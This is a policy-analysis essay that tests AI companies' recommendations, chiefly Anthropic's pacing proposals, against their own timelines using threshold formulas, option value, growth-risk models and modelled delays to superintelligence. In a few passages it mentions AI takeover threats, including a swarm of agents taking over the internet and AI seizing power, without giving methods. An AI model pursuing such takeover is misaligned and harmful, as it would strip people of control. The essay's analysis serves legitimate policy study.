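Among the measures with a downside, publicising misuse has an extra problem. The lost credibility matters only if the danger fails to appear, but a demonstration could inspire an attacker whether AI comes early or late. With *B* = 4 and *C* = 1 again, and a copycat harm of 1 in both cases, the gain falls to 3, the loss rises to 2, and the threshold doubles from 20% to 40%.

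Clark's choice to stop at the no-regret list is easier to defend on his shorter forecast than on his longer one. He gave no figure for late 2026 or 2027, but if "might be right" meant 25%, declining to back compulsory testing made sense only if he thought *B* was at most three times *C*. That is believable for someone who had just watched the fight over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and who feared that another such fight would set regulation back for years. On his longer forecast, powerful AI would probably arrive by January 2029. If testing would be needed by then, declining to back it made sense only if *B* was smaller than *C*, meaning that friction and backlash in a world without powerful AI would be worse than going untested in a world with it.

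But Clark hadn't rejected the burdensome measures. He pointed out the mismatch himself, saying that the questions had no obvious answers and that people were right to expect companies like his to find some. Fifteen months later, Amodei asked for compulsory third-party testing. This could reflect a rise in Anthropic's probability of early arrival, but it could also reflect a fall in *C*, since asking may have become politically easier.

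### Whether advice should change with every forecast

Some campaigners for a pause object to checking recommendations against timelines. They think a sound policy shouldn't depend on the latest timeline, and that anyone whose advice changes whenever a new model comes out has chosen a fragile policy. They also think timelines distort planning, because people abandon a project that would do most of its good in 2029 for a rushed, worse one, as though nothing achieved after the median date could count.

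A policy is robust when every probability the actor might reasonably come to hold lies on the same side of the threshold. If someone thinks a pause is worth adopting at 5%, a forecast that moves from 50% to 80% gives them no reason to change their recommendation, and a critic who accuses them of ignoring the news is mistaken. The complaint about planning is also fair, because a median is only one point in a distribution, and a project can pay off in the half of cases where AI arrives after the median date.

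The argument can't make the case for a pause independent of timelines for everybody. A threshold of 5% assumes that the pause would do at least 19 times as much good in the early case as harm in the late one, and Erdil, who thinks it is too early to pause, would dispute that. So an actor who claims that its advice is robust still needs to estimate *B*/*C*, though it no longer needs a precise forecast. The objection also overlooks a use of forecasts, since people who have never thought about AI risk, including many in government, may take it seriously only when someone shows them evidence about dates.

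### The value of waiting to learn

The formula assumes a choice between acting now and never acting. Often an actor can also wait and learn more, which changes the threshold when one of the choices can't be undone. The idea comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop wilderness when the value of preserving it is still uncertain. Preservation leaves the option of developing later, but development can't be undone, so the chance of learning more counts in favour of preservation. Economists call this advantage quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

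Suppose the measure with *B* = 4 and *C* = 1 is permanent, and that within a year everyone will know whether AI is coming early. An actor who waits avoids *C*, but gains only 3 if AI comes early, because it loses a year of protection. Acting now is worth 4*p* − (1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 1, and waiting is worth 3*p*. Acting now is therefore better only if *p* is above 50%, up from the earlier threshold of 20%, and an actor who puts *p* at 40% can reasonably recommend waiting.

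If the government can repeal the measure after a year, and this cuts the loss in the late case from 1 to 0.2, acting now beats waiting whenever *p* is above about 17%. So when an actor opposes a permanent testing law because they might regret it, a reviewer should ask whether they would support one that expires after a year or two. If they oppose that as well, regret isn't their main reason.

Pauker and Kassirer needed two thresholds because learning more usually involves some loss. A doctor should neither test nor treat when the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, test first when it is between the two, and treat at once when it is above the upper one. In the permanent case, if finding out about AI involves a loss of 0.15, it is worth doing when the probability is between 5% and about 43%. Clark's first two measures, evaluating models and monitoring the economy, are tests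 in this sense. An actor whose probability is between the thresholds can recommend these measures without recommending anything stronger, as long as it says what result would change its mind.

Option value counts against whichever commitment is harder to reverse, so it doesn't always favour caution about AI. Someone who thinks humanity could never take back control from a superintelligence has a reason to delay building one. But option value is also a reason to delay a ban for anyone who thinks a temporary ban would become permanent, enforced by an apparatus that no government would dismantle.

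Where the information comes from also matters. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting, as when a side effect takes years to appear, from learning by doing, as when only a larger system reveals the problem. Waiting delays the benefits, while scaling up may commit society to something dangerous. They prove that a cap on how fast the technology can grow, adjusted as evidence comes in, gives the best worst-case result for a regulator who doesn't know what a company will learn or how far its interests depart from society's. Limiting growth now preserves the option of halting it later. But the model treats the technology as irreversible and lets the regulator adjust the cap freely, so it doesn't cover the fear that regulation itself would be irreversible.

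### How much risk growth is worth

*B* and *C* depend on an actor's values as well as on facts the actor could in principle get right. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones calculates how much difference values can make by asking what risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for much faster growth. The answer depends mainly on γ, a number that describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

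In his simpler model, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Americans today value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, and that multiple rises as they get richer. Society should keep using the AI until the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10. With logarithmic utility, this takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches one in three. With γ at 2, it takes four and a half years and the acceptable total risk is 4%. With γ at 3, the acceptable total risk is 2%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the target multiple is only 5, which Americans have already passed, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever the value of γ.

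A richer model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk and includes the possibility that AI lengthens lives. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. "Longer lives" means AI halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
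| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

People who all expect AGI in 2028 and put the chance of extinction at 10% can still have reason to choose differently. With nearly logarithmic utility, they should go ahead. With γ at 2, they should refuse, even for infinite wealth, unless they also expect AI to lengthen lives. Longer life matters so much because it is the same kind of good as survival, and its value isn't capped the way the value of consumption is. When an executive defends fast development by promising cures, the argument may depend mostly on that promise, so a critic should ask how soon the cures would arrive and whether slower development would really mean losing them.

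Jones acknowledges the main objection to his model, which is that it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is far worse, and their view would lower the acceptable risk. His model also leaves out the option of making AI safer before using it. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses and, after correcting a code error in 2025, found that some pause was optimal in certain cases. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also has results that are extremely sensitive to risk aversion, but it concludes that even under logarithmic utility, which favors growth, society spends far too little on AI safety.

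### Whose lives count

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the danger of AI widely known, calculates a much higher acceptable risk by counting years of life. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and give them about 1,400. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

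A more realistic choice is how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting is worthwhile for as long as it removes more danger than it adds through ordinary deaths. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate today (2.5%), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (0.07%), and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk, Bostrom's formula implies launching when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

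If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to deploy is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. That means waiting eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and a little over nine years if it starts at 50%. If research halves the risk every year, it is best to wait until the risk is about 3%, which takes two and a half years from 20% and just under four from 50%. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

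People with the same forecast should also want different launch dates depending on their circumstances. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose from a failed launch and may not live to see a later one. A healthy 25-year-old in a rich country has more to lose and can wait longer.

The chief objection to this model is that it counts only people who already exist. If someone values future generations at 10,000 years of life for each person alive today, and believes that humanity would survive without superintelligence, the highest acceptable risk drops from 97% to about 12%. At 100,000 years it is close to 1%. Bostrom would dispute that humanity is otherwise safe, but in the online discussion of the paper he said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct moral view. His preface there explains that he had left the analysis of existential risk for later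 work. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. But Bostrom writes that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy, so an actor who cites the 97% as a reason to race is adding a premise that Bostrom didn't supply.

Some apparent conflicts of values are disagreements about *r*. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a leading AI company that must keep the risk of catastrophe below roughly 1% a month without falling more than a year behind its full-speed schedule. In the scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's estimates, full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The company can meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. If productivity is somewhat above that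 minimum, the company can cut the risk to 8% by first putting all its computing power into safety research and then developing AI a year late. Customers would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have had from AI services over five years. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so two people with the same timeline, the same estimate of the risk and the same values can still disagree about whether the delay is worthwhile.

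The requirement to use one set of assumptions throughout also applies to values. An executive who defends speed on behalf of patients who will die waiting for a cure is counting lives as Bostrom does, with no weight on future generations. If the same executive asks for government money for safety research because the whole human future is at stake, they are now giving future generations enormous weight, and the earlier case for speed may fail under that weighting.

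## Whether the measure would come in time and be large enough

The threshold formula assumes that a measure starts working as soon as someone adopts it. Many measures that AI companies and governments recommend take years to have any effect, so an actor who expects powerful AI soon may be recommending something that would take effect only after powerful AI arrives. A measure can also take effect in time but do far less than the actor says the danger requires.

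### The timing test

The timing test compares a measure's lead time, which is the time between adopting it and its taking effect, with the actor's own timeline. If the actor's median is *m* years away and the yearly chance of arrival is constant, the chance that a measure with a lead time of *L* years is ready first is

0.5^(*L*/*m*)

If an actor's median AI timeline is three years, a measure that takes five years has a 31% chance of being ready before the AI arrives, and one that takes ten years has about a 10% chance.

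| Actor's median | Lead time of 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 25% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 3 years | 79% | 63% | 31% | 10% |
| 10 years | 93% | 87% | 71% | 50% |
| 24 years (about 2050) | 97% | 94% | 87% | 75% |

A measure that has a low chance of coming in time can still be worth recommending, but the actor has to claim a larger benefit for it. If the measure is worthless when late and costs the same either way, its benefit when on time must be more than three times its cost at a 31% chance, and more than ten times at a 10% chance.

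The formula only approximates the actor's own distribution. With Amodei's median of about two years, it gives a ten-year measure a 3% chance of being ready first, but in February 2026 he put 10% on a wait of more than ten years, and a critic should use that figure. The time it takes to adopt a measure also has to be added to the lead time. Amodei himself described political institutions as slow in June 2026, comparing them to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree. If a law takes two years to pass and one to apply, the formula should use three years.

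Some measures are worth taking even if powerful AI arrives before they are finished. Clark's no-regret list of March 2025 included investment in chip factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, about four and a half years later. Clark thought powerful AI would probably arrive by January 2029, less than four years after he wrote, so on his forecast a factory that took as long would probably open after powerful AI arrived. His recommendation still fits his forecast, because a country with powerful AI would still want chips. The delay would be a problem for someone with the same forecast who recommended the factory as a safeguard that had to be in place before powerful AI arrived.

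### Anthropic's March 2025 submission

In its 6 March response to the White House's request for advice on a national AI plan, Anthropic (2025) said that powerful AI would "be built during this Administration" and could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In its public announcement of the submission, Anthropic said more firmly that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. The submission gives an early date and a latest date, and the announcement gives a central one. A fair test uses the whole range, from late 2026 to the end of the Administration in January 2029, which left the recommendations about 20 to 46 months to take effect.

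| Recommendation | What has to happen before it works | What is lost if powerful AI comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing of AI for national security risks | Agencies hire specialists, obtain classified computing and design the tests | Most of its value, since its purpose is to find threats before they materialise |
| Tighter export controls on chips | Officials change the rules and enforce them | Some of its value, since chips already sold stay sold |
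| Better security at AI companies | Agencies write standards and issue clearances, and companies rebuild their systems | Most of its value, since nobody can recover a stolen model |
| 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Agencies grant permits, and developers build plants and power lines | Little, since AI needs power after it arrives too |
| Wider use of AI in government | Agencies list their tasks and buy systems | Little |
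| Better data on how AI affects the economy | Statistical agencies change their surveys | The record of what the economy looked like before |

Testing fits the timeline worst. Anthropic thought the law should require companies to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks, but that the government first had to be able to produce such evidence and deliberate about it. The lead times add up, because agencies must build the capacity, run the tests and debate the results before Congress begins to legislate. Amodei asked for compulsory testing 15 months later, in June 2026. In November, as the period in which Anthropic had expected powerful AI began, he was still proposing it for a future law. A company that took its early date seriously could have asked in 2025 for a law that would start to apply when tests found a specified danger. The debate and legislation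 would then have happened while there was still time for them. Anthropic already had some evidence to offer, since the submission described "concerning improvements" in how well its newest model could help with parts of biological weapons development.

The most ambitious request was for power. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Pushes White House For Major Energy Buildout*, OpenAI told the White House that the United States had added 51 gigawatts of capacity in 2024. At that rate, Anthropic's target would have taken about a third of the capacity added between March 2025 and the end of 2027, or just over half if "by 2027" meant the start of the year. The submission proposed shortening the lead time through measures including faster permits, quicker approval of transmission lines and the use of federal land. The government's AI Action Plan addressed permitting in July 2025, which Anthropic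 welcomed. But projects still have to be built once they have permits, and the research group Epoch AI expects the lead times of computing projects to lengthen as the projects grow.

In March 2025, Anthropic said that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027. In a July report on energy, it moved that estimate to 2028 and projected two gigawatts for 2027. It also said the country would need at least 50 gigawatts for AI by 2028.

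A delay in supplying power matters because the forecast may depend on that power. The submission warned that without more energy, American developers might have to postpone crucial research. If powerful AI requires a five-gigawatt training run, delaying the run by a year should push the forecast back by a year too. If it doesn't, powerful AI could arrive before the power plants, which would then serve to run the models for customers and the government. Either position is coherent, but a company can't use the first to ask for permits and the second to defend its date. The range Amodei gave in February 2026 ran to early 2028 or 2029, which leaves room for a year's delay.

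### What Amodei said was needed

A measure passes the size test if it achieves what the actor itself says is needed. If Lifland is right that the world needs many years of slowdown, Amodei's plan is dangerously inadequate. That would mean Amodei is mistaken about the danger, but it wouldn't make him inconsistent.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) offers a standard for judging whether a slowdown would come in time and be long enough. Amodei wrote that if slowing down gave companies "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used it to advance alignment, "we could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He thought researchers could use the time to study deception, cheating and cyberattacks directly in current models.

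The sentence is less precise than it looks. He said that a year or two would help greatly, without saying that four months would be useless. He also didn't say which capabilities are critical, which matters because the same measure can delay one milestone by twice as much as another. Still, a year or two is the only amount of time he said would greatly reduce risk, so it is the fair figure to compare with his measures.

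His plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The first step makes promises verifiable but doesn't slow anyone down by itself, so any extra year had to come from the other two, which Anthropic couldn't carry out alone.

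### The steps announced in November

In the sequel, Amodei outlined a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, allow outside testing, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier development more generally, by blocking models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

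The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. It would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version covers each model that advances the frontier. During those 14 days, the company can continue the same research with older models.

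The company also postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. According to a passage from the essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, so it moved the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would have to steal to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he would extend it if necessary.

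### How much delay the steps would produce

Two groups estimated the effect within days. Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, gave figures for all three measures. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modelled how much the two waiting periods would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI).

| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Estimate by |
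|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | AI able to do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
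| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. He assumed, generously by his own account, that the legal wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. He also assumed that Anthropic would keep to the 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. The pretraining delay has the smallest effect because it happens once and doesn't stop other research, so Anthropic can keep improving its methods and presumably start the run in January with better ones. Lifland suspects that the true figure is slightly higher than his model's.

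### Why a short wait can cause a longer delay

A 60-day wait before each new model is used could delay superintelligence by 126 days, because the delays add up across models. A single wait delays progress by less than 60 days, since research continues with the best model already in use, which, as Gould and Bostock point out, is only slightly behind. But the research is still slower during the wait, so the next model arrives late. That model then has its own wait before it can be used for research, which delays its successor further.

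A toy calculation shows how the losses add up. Suppose AI does all the research, and the speed of research doubles every 90 days when each new model goes to work at once. Write *g* for that rate of growth. With a wait of *w* days, today's progress depends on the model of *w* days ago, which was weaker by a factor of e^(−*rw*), where *r* is the new rate of growth. So

*r* = *g* e^(−*rw*)

A 60-day wait adds about 35 days to each 90-day doubling, and a 14-day wait adds about 9. The delay per doubling is shorter than the wait itself, but over four doublings it adds up to about 140 days with the 60-day wait and 37 days with the 14-day wait, more than twice the wait in each case.

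The real model is far more detailed, and the toy figures come close to Gould and Bostock's partly because four is a convenient number of doublings. But the toy version explains two patterns in the table. The same wait delays later milestones more, because more rounds of improvement come before them. And making the wait 4.3 times as long, from 14 to 60 days, makes the delay to superintelligence only 3.4 times as long, because when growth is slower, the older model is less far behind.

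### One model, two analyses

Gould and Bostock ran the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, so their results don't independently support Lifland's. Their agreement makes a calculation error less likely, but any mistaken assumption in the model would distort both sets of figures. Such mistakes are possible, since the project's August forecasts had nearly ruled out the acceleration that METR's estimates implied in November.

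In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) modified the group's model to split AI's ability to judge research into two skills, predicting which small experiments will work at full scale and telling whether a good test score reflects anything of real value. The second skill is hard to measure and therefore hard to train, so ronbodkin assumed it improves at one sixth of the speed. AI that can do nearly all white-collar work then arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 at the faster rate. Changing this one assumption moves the date by 20 months, four times the longest delay in the table.

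The modelled delays also depend on how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration is due to AI. METR guessed about 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for less than 50%, because a company has a strong reason to give more computing power (compute) to researchers who become more productive, and the extra compute also speeds up progress. If he is right, keeping new models out of research removes less of the acceleration, and the modelled delays are probably too long.

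Häggström made his estimate without the model. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, and that each 14-day wait would halt progress completely. Six waits of 14 days make 84 days. He offered this as a generous figure and thought that six generations might be far too many. It is more than twice Gould and Bostock's 37 days, mostly because he assumed a complete halt, while some research would continue during each wait.

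Whether research halts during the wait matters more for the legal proposal. Häggström calculates that six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540 days, roughly the year or more that Amodei wanted. Someone who thought research would stop completely during each wait could sincerely believe the proposal was large enough. But the proposal bars only the use of the newest model, and Anthropic would know better than anyone how much its researchers can do with the previous one.

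### Comparing the delay with a year or two

The legal wait gains less than half a year on either analysis. Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals wouldn't gain the extra year or two. Lifland calls the wait a good first step but wants it to be longer. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a wait of about seven months would make AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrive a year later. If each added month of waiting delays AI by less, as in the toy calculation, the wait would need to be longer than seven months.

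In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026), also of the AI Futures Project, propose a measure of the size Amodei described. Companies would disclose how they use their compute, auditors would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share going to capabilities research. The rest would go to customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster, by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

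A cap works faster than a wait because experiments need compute. Tadepalli uses an equation in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Larsen and Dean's example company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research. If it had to cut that to 15% and its labour stayed the same, its progress would immediately slow to about half its former speed. The real fall could be larger, since AIs that do research need compute too. A wait has hardly any effect at first, but more as the models improve. For this reason, elifland and romeo (2026) say in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that the best policy, political feasibility aside, would combine the two.

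### What can be said for the steps

Amodei described Anthropic's measures as first steps towards the framework he wants in law, and never claimed that they would gain a year. A small first step is coherent if the later ones could plausibly add up to what is needed. They could if the agency lengthened the legal wait to seven months or more, or if the power to block unsafe models held companies back for long enough. None of the modelled delays includes that power, whose effect would depend on how often the government used it. The plan as a whole can therefore pass the size test, but only if a future agency makes the necessary decisions.

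The pretraining delay was meant to give Anthropic time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, so the number of days by which it postpones dangerous capabilities is a poor measure of its success. It would be better to ask in January whether the weights are harder to steal. Yet Amodei announced the delay under the heading "Pacing the Frontier" and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, so "very substantial" describes how much Anthropic gave up. A company can give up that much and still postpone the danger by only a few days.

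One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the sacrifice was real, since Anthropic might have finished a round of pretraining and moved its compute to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another thought an employee would expose such a blatant deception. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if their agreement with Anthropic lets them publish the answer.

Short leads over American rivals explain Anthropic's small steps but not a weak law, because the law would bind every rival except foreign ones. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which is less than the upper end of "a year or two". But months may be the wrong measure of the lead. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, which becomes more valuable as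 AI takes over the research, and that a slowdown might reduce the country's overall speed little or not at all. If so, the US could adopt a stricter law without giving up its lead.

A measure can also be defended on grounds other than delay. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic had also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Such work can reduce the risk without postponing anything. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller, without changing when AI reaches each capability. In Gan's baseline, this does nearly as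 well as the best policy he tested that also cuts capabilities research.

Gan's result supplies a bridging assumption that could make Amodei's position coherent, namely that the risk depends less on how many months the world gains than on how much good safety work companies do in those months. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Amodei in much this way, as believing that excellent operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, but he thinks the best practice Anthropic has in mind is still woefully inadequate. The assumption also fits poorly with September's essay, which tied the large reduction in risk to both an extra year or two and the work done in that time. If Amodei now thinks a few months of better work would be enough, he should say so.

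### The timing of a speed limit

Both the 15% cap and the legal wait depend on an early start, and the estimates for them assume a start in January 2027. The wait needs an act of Congress, which could take years. The swarm of agents that Amodei warned about in September might be able to take over the internet between March and September 2027, and a law that took a year from January would come after that. It would also come after many of the dates that Lifland and colleagues derived for the superhuman AI researcher. Their full model gave February 2027 when they fitted it to METR's estimate, a simpler model gave July or September 2027, and other methods gave late 2027 to mid-2028. A late start would also reduce the delay, because fewer models would have to wait.

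The 14-day wait could start almost immediately. Lifland values it partly as practice, since a company that has already worked out which uses of a new model count as capabilities research could comply with a longer wait sooner. But if Amodei's dates are right, the greater need is for a large measure that can start within months. An agreement among the leading companies might be quick enough, though Amodei has said that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

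## What spending and personal choices reveal about beliefs

The checks so far assume that an actor believes its stated forecast. Critics who doubt this often look at what the actor buys or gives up. They argue that a company that really expected AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" within two years would borrow all it could to run more of it, and that a researcher who really expected AI to kill everyone wouldn't pay into a pension. A revealed belief is one that someone attributes to an actor based on its choices rather than its statements.

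The philosopher Frank Ramsey's 1926 essay *Truth and Probability* gives the classic version of this idea. He imagined a traveller at a crossroads who thinks he knows which road to take, but can see someone across the fields who could tell him. The further he is willing to walk to ask, the less sure he must be. Ramsey knew that betting for money measures belief only crudely, because an extra pound matters less to a rich person and some people enjoy gambling. He therefore started from propositions whose truth the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as how a coin lands. The arrival of superintelligence is not such a proposition, because hardly anyone is indifferent to it.

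In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms acts as if they assigned a probability to every event and a utility to every outcome, then picked the option with the highest expected utility. But he could infer a single set of probabilities from those choices only by assuming that a given prize is worth the same to the person whichever event occurs.

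### Why choices alone can't separate belief from value

Suppose option *a* has utility *u*(*a*, *s*) if the world turns out to be in state *s*, and a person gives that state a probability of *p*(*s*). The option's expected utility is the sum of *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) over all the states. Now take any other probabilities *q*(*s*) that rule out the same states as *p* and no others, and replace each utility with

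[*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)] × *u*(*a*, *s*)

Multiplying this by *q*(*s*) gives *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) again, so every option's expected utility is unchanged. Two people with different beliefs will therefore make all the same choices if the difference in their values exactly offsets the difference in their beliefs.

The table shows two companies deciding whether to buy a very large amount of computing power. The purchase will pay for itself only if demand for AI grows soon enough.

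| | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that demand arrives in time | 50% | 20% |
| Utility of buying if it does | +1 | +2.5 |
| Utility of buying if it doesn't | −4 | −2.5 |
| Expected utility of buying | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The believer refuses because ruin would hurt four times as much as success would help. The sceptic cares equally about both and refuses because success is unlikely. They would also make the same choice about a purchase half the size, or about insurance against a late arrival, provided the same factor applies to every outcome in a state. Someone with a complete record of both companies' purchases couldn't tell which was the believer.

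*State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, showed that even the choice of currency can change the probabilities an observer infers from someone's bets. Suppose a dollar will soon be worth either 100 yen or 150 yen, and someone is indifferent between winning a dollar at the low rate and winning a dollar at the high one. An observer who counts in dollars will conclude that they give each rate a 50% chance. But they are also indifferent between 100 yen at the low rate and 150 yen at the high one, so an observer who counts in yen will conclude that they give the low rate a 60% chance. The problem is worse for bets on superintelligence, since nobody knows whether money would be worth more afterwards or nothing at all.

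Economists have drawn wrong conclusions from choices in much simpler settings. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the other player rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people care about fairness. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) worked through six types of proposer, combining two sets of values with three beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, but two of those four are entirely selfish and offer half because they expect the other player to reject anything less.

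Manski concluded that economists should ask people for their probabilities as well as observe what they do. Since the early 1990s, surveys have asked people about their chances of losing a job, being a victim of crime or making money on shares. Applying this advice to a chief executive with an audience needs some care, because he or she has more reason than a survey respondent to distort the answer. But an outsider can combine a stated probability with a choice to infer the person's values, and then judge whether those values are believable. By the threshold formula, a company that claims to be 95% sure a bet will succeed and still turns it down must think it would lose more than 19 times as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding.

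### Why Anthropic didn't buy a trillion dollars of compute

Anthropic had been stressing that it bought compute more responsibly than its competitors. In the February 2026 interview, Patel told Amodei that this would make sense for someone with more moderate timelines, but that a company expecting a "country of geniuses" should want the biggest data centre it could get.

Amodei replied, "It actually all fits together." He was confident about when the technology would arrive but much less sure when customers would pay for it. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two after the country of geniuses, and that the delay could be as long as five years, though he doubted it. He gave the example of drug discovery, where even an AI that was perfect at inventing cures would have to wait for trials, factories and regulators.

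Spending on compute is hard to plan because a company has to order data centres a year or two before it uses them. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to an annual rate of around $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027, enough to pay for $1 trillion of compute a year. But if Anthropic ordered that much compute and revenue reached only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would reach $250 billion by the end of 2027.

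If ruin would cost Anthropic four times as much as success would gain it, buying makes sense only above 80% confidence, so declining to buy shows only that the company was less confident than that. Amodei had called arrival within one to three years a "50/50 thing". Declining was the better choice at those odds, and a $1 trillion order would have been much harder to reconcile with his forecast.

Even the 80% applies to the revenue rather than the technology. If a company is 90% sure that the country of geniuses will arrive in time, and 60% sure that the revenue would then follow in time, it has a 54% chance of being able to pay its bills. Certainty about the technology would raise that chance only to 60%, so the company would still decline.

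Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether four is the right ratio, and Patel's best objections imply that it is too high. He said that if no existing company wanted to employ the geniuses, they could start their own companies, or Anthropic could have them do AI research. Extra compute would then be worth far more than Amodei allowed. If Anthropic's gain from it were three times the loss from ruin, the threshold would fall to 25%, and someone with a 50% forecast should probably buy unless they doubted that the revenue would follow. Amodei responded by asking how much more a company would gain from $1 trillion of compute a year than from $300 billion. Patel said it would gain a lot if a competitor had bought the trillion. Amodei granted only that there would be some gain.

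They were therefore disagreeing about how much a country of geniuses would be worth to its owner, and Patel suggested that they might be defining the phrase differently. He meant geniuses who would justify spending $5 trillion, while Amodei meant brilliant ones who would still need approval from a food company's legal department before the company could use them. A critic could fairly ask whether Amodei describes AI as equally limited when he discusses its dangers. If his argument requires AI to be slow to earn money but quick to overthrow governments, he has to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that an AI could seize power without waiting for a customer to approve a purchase.

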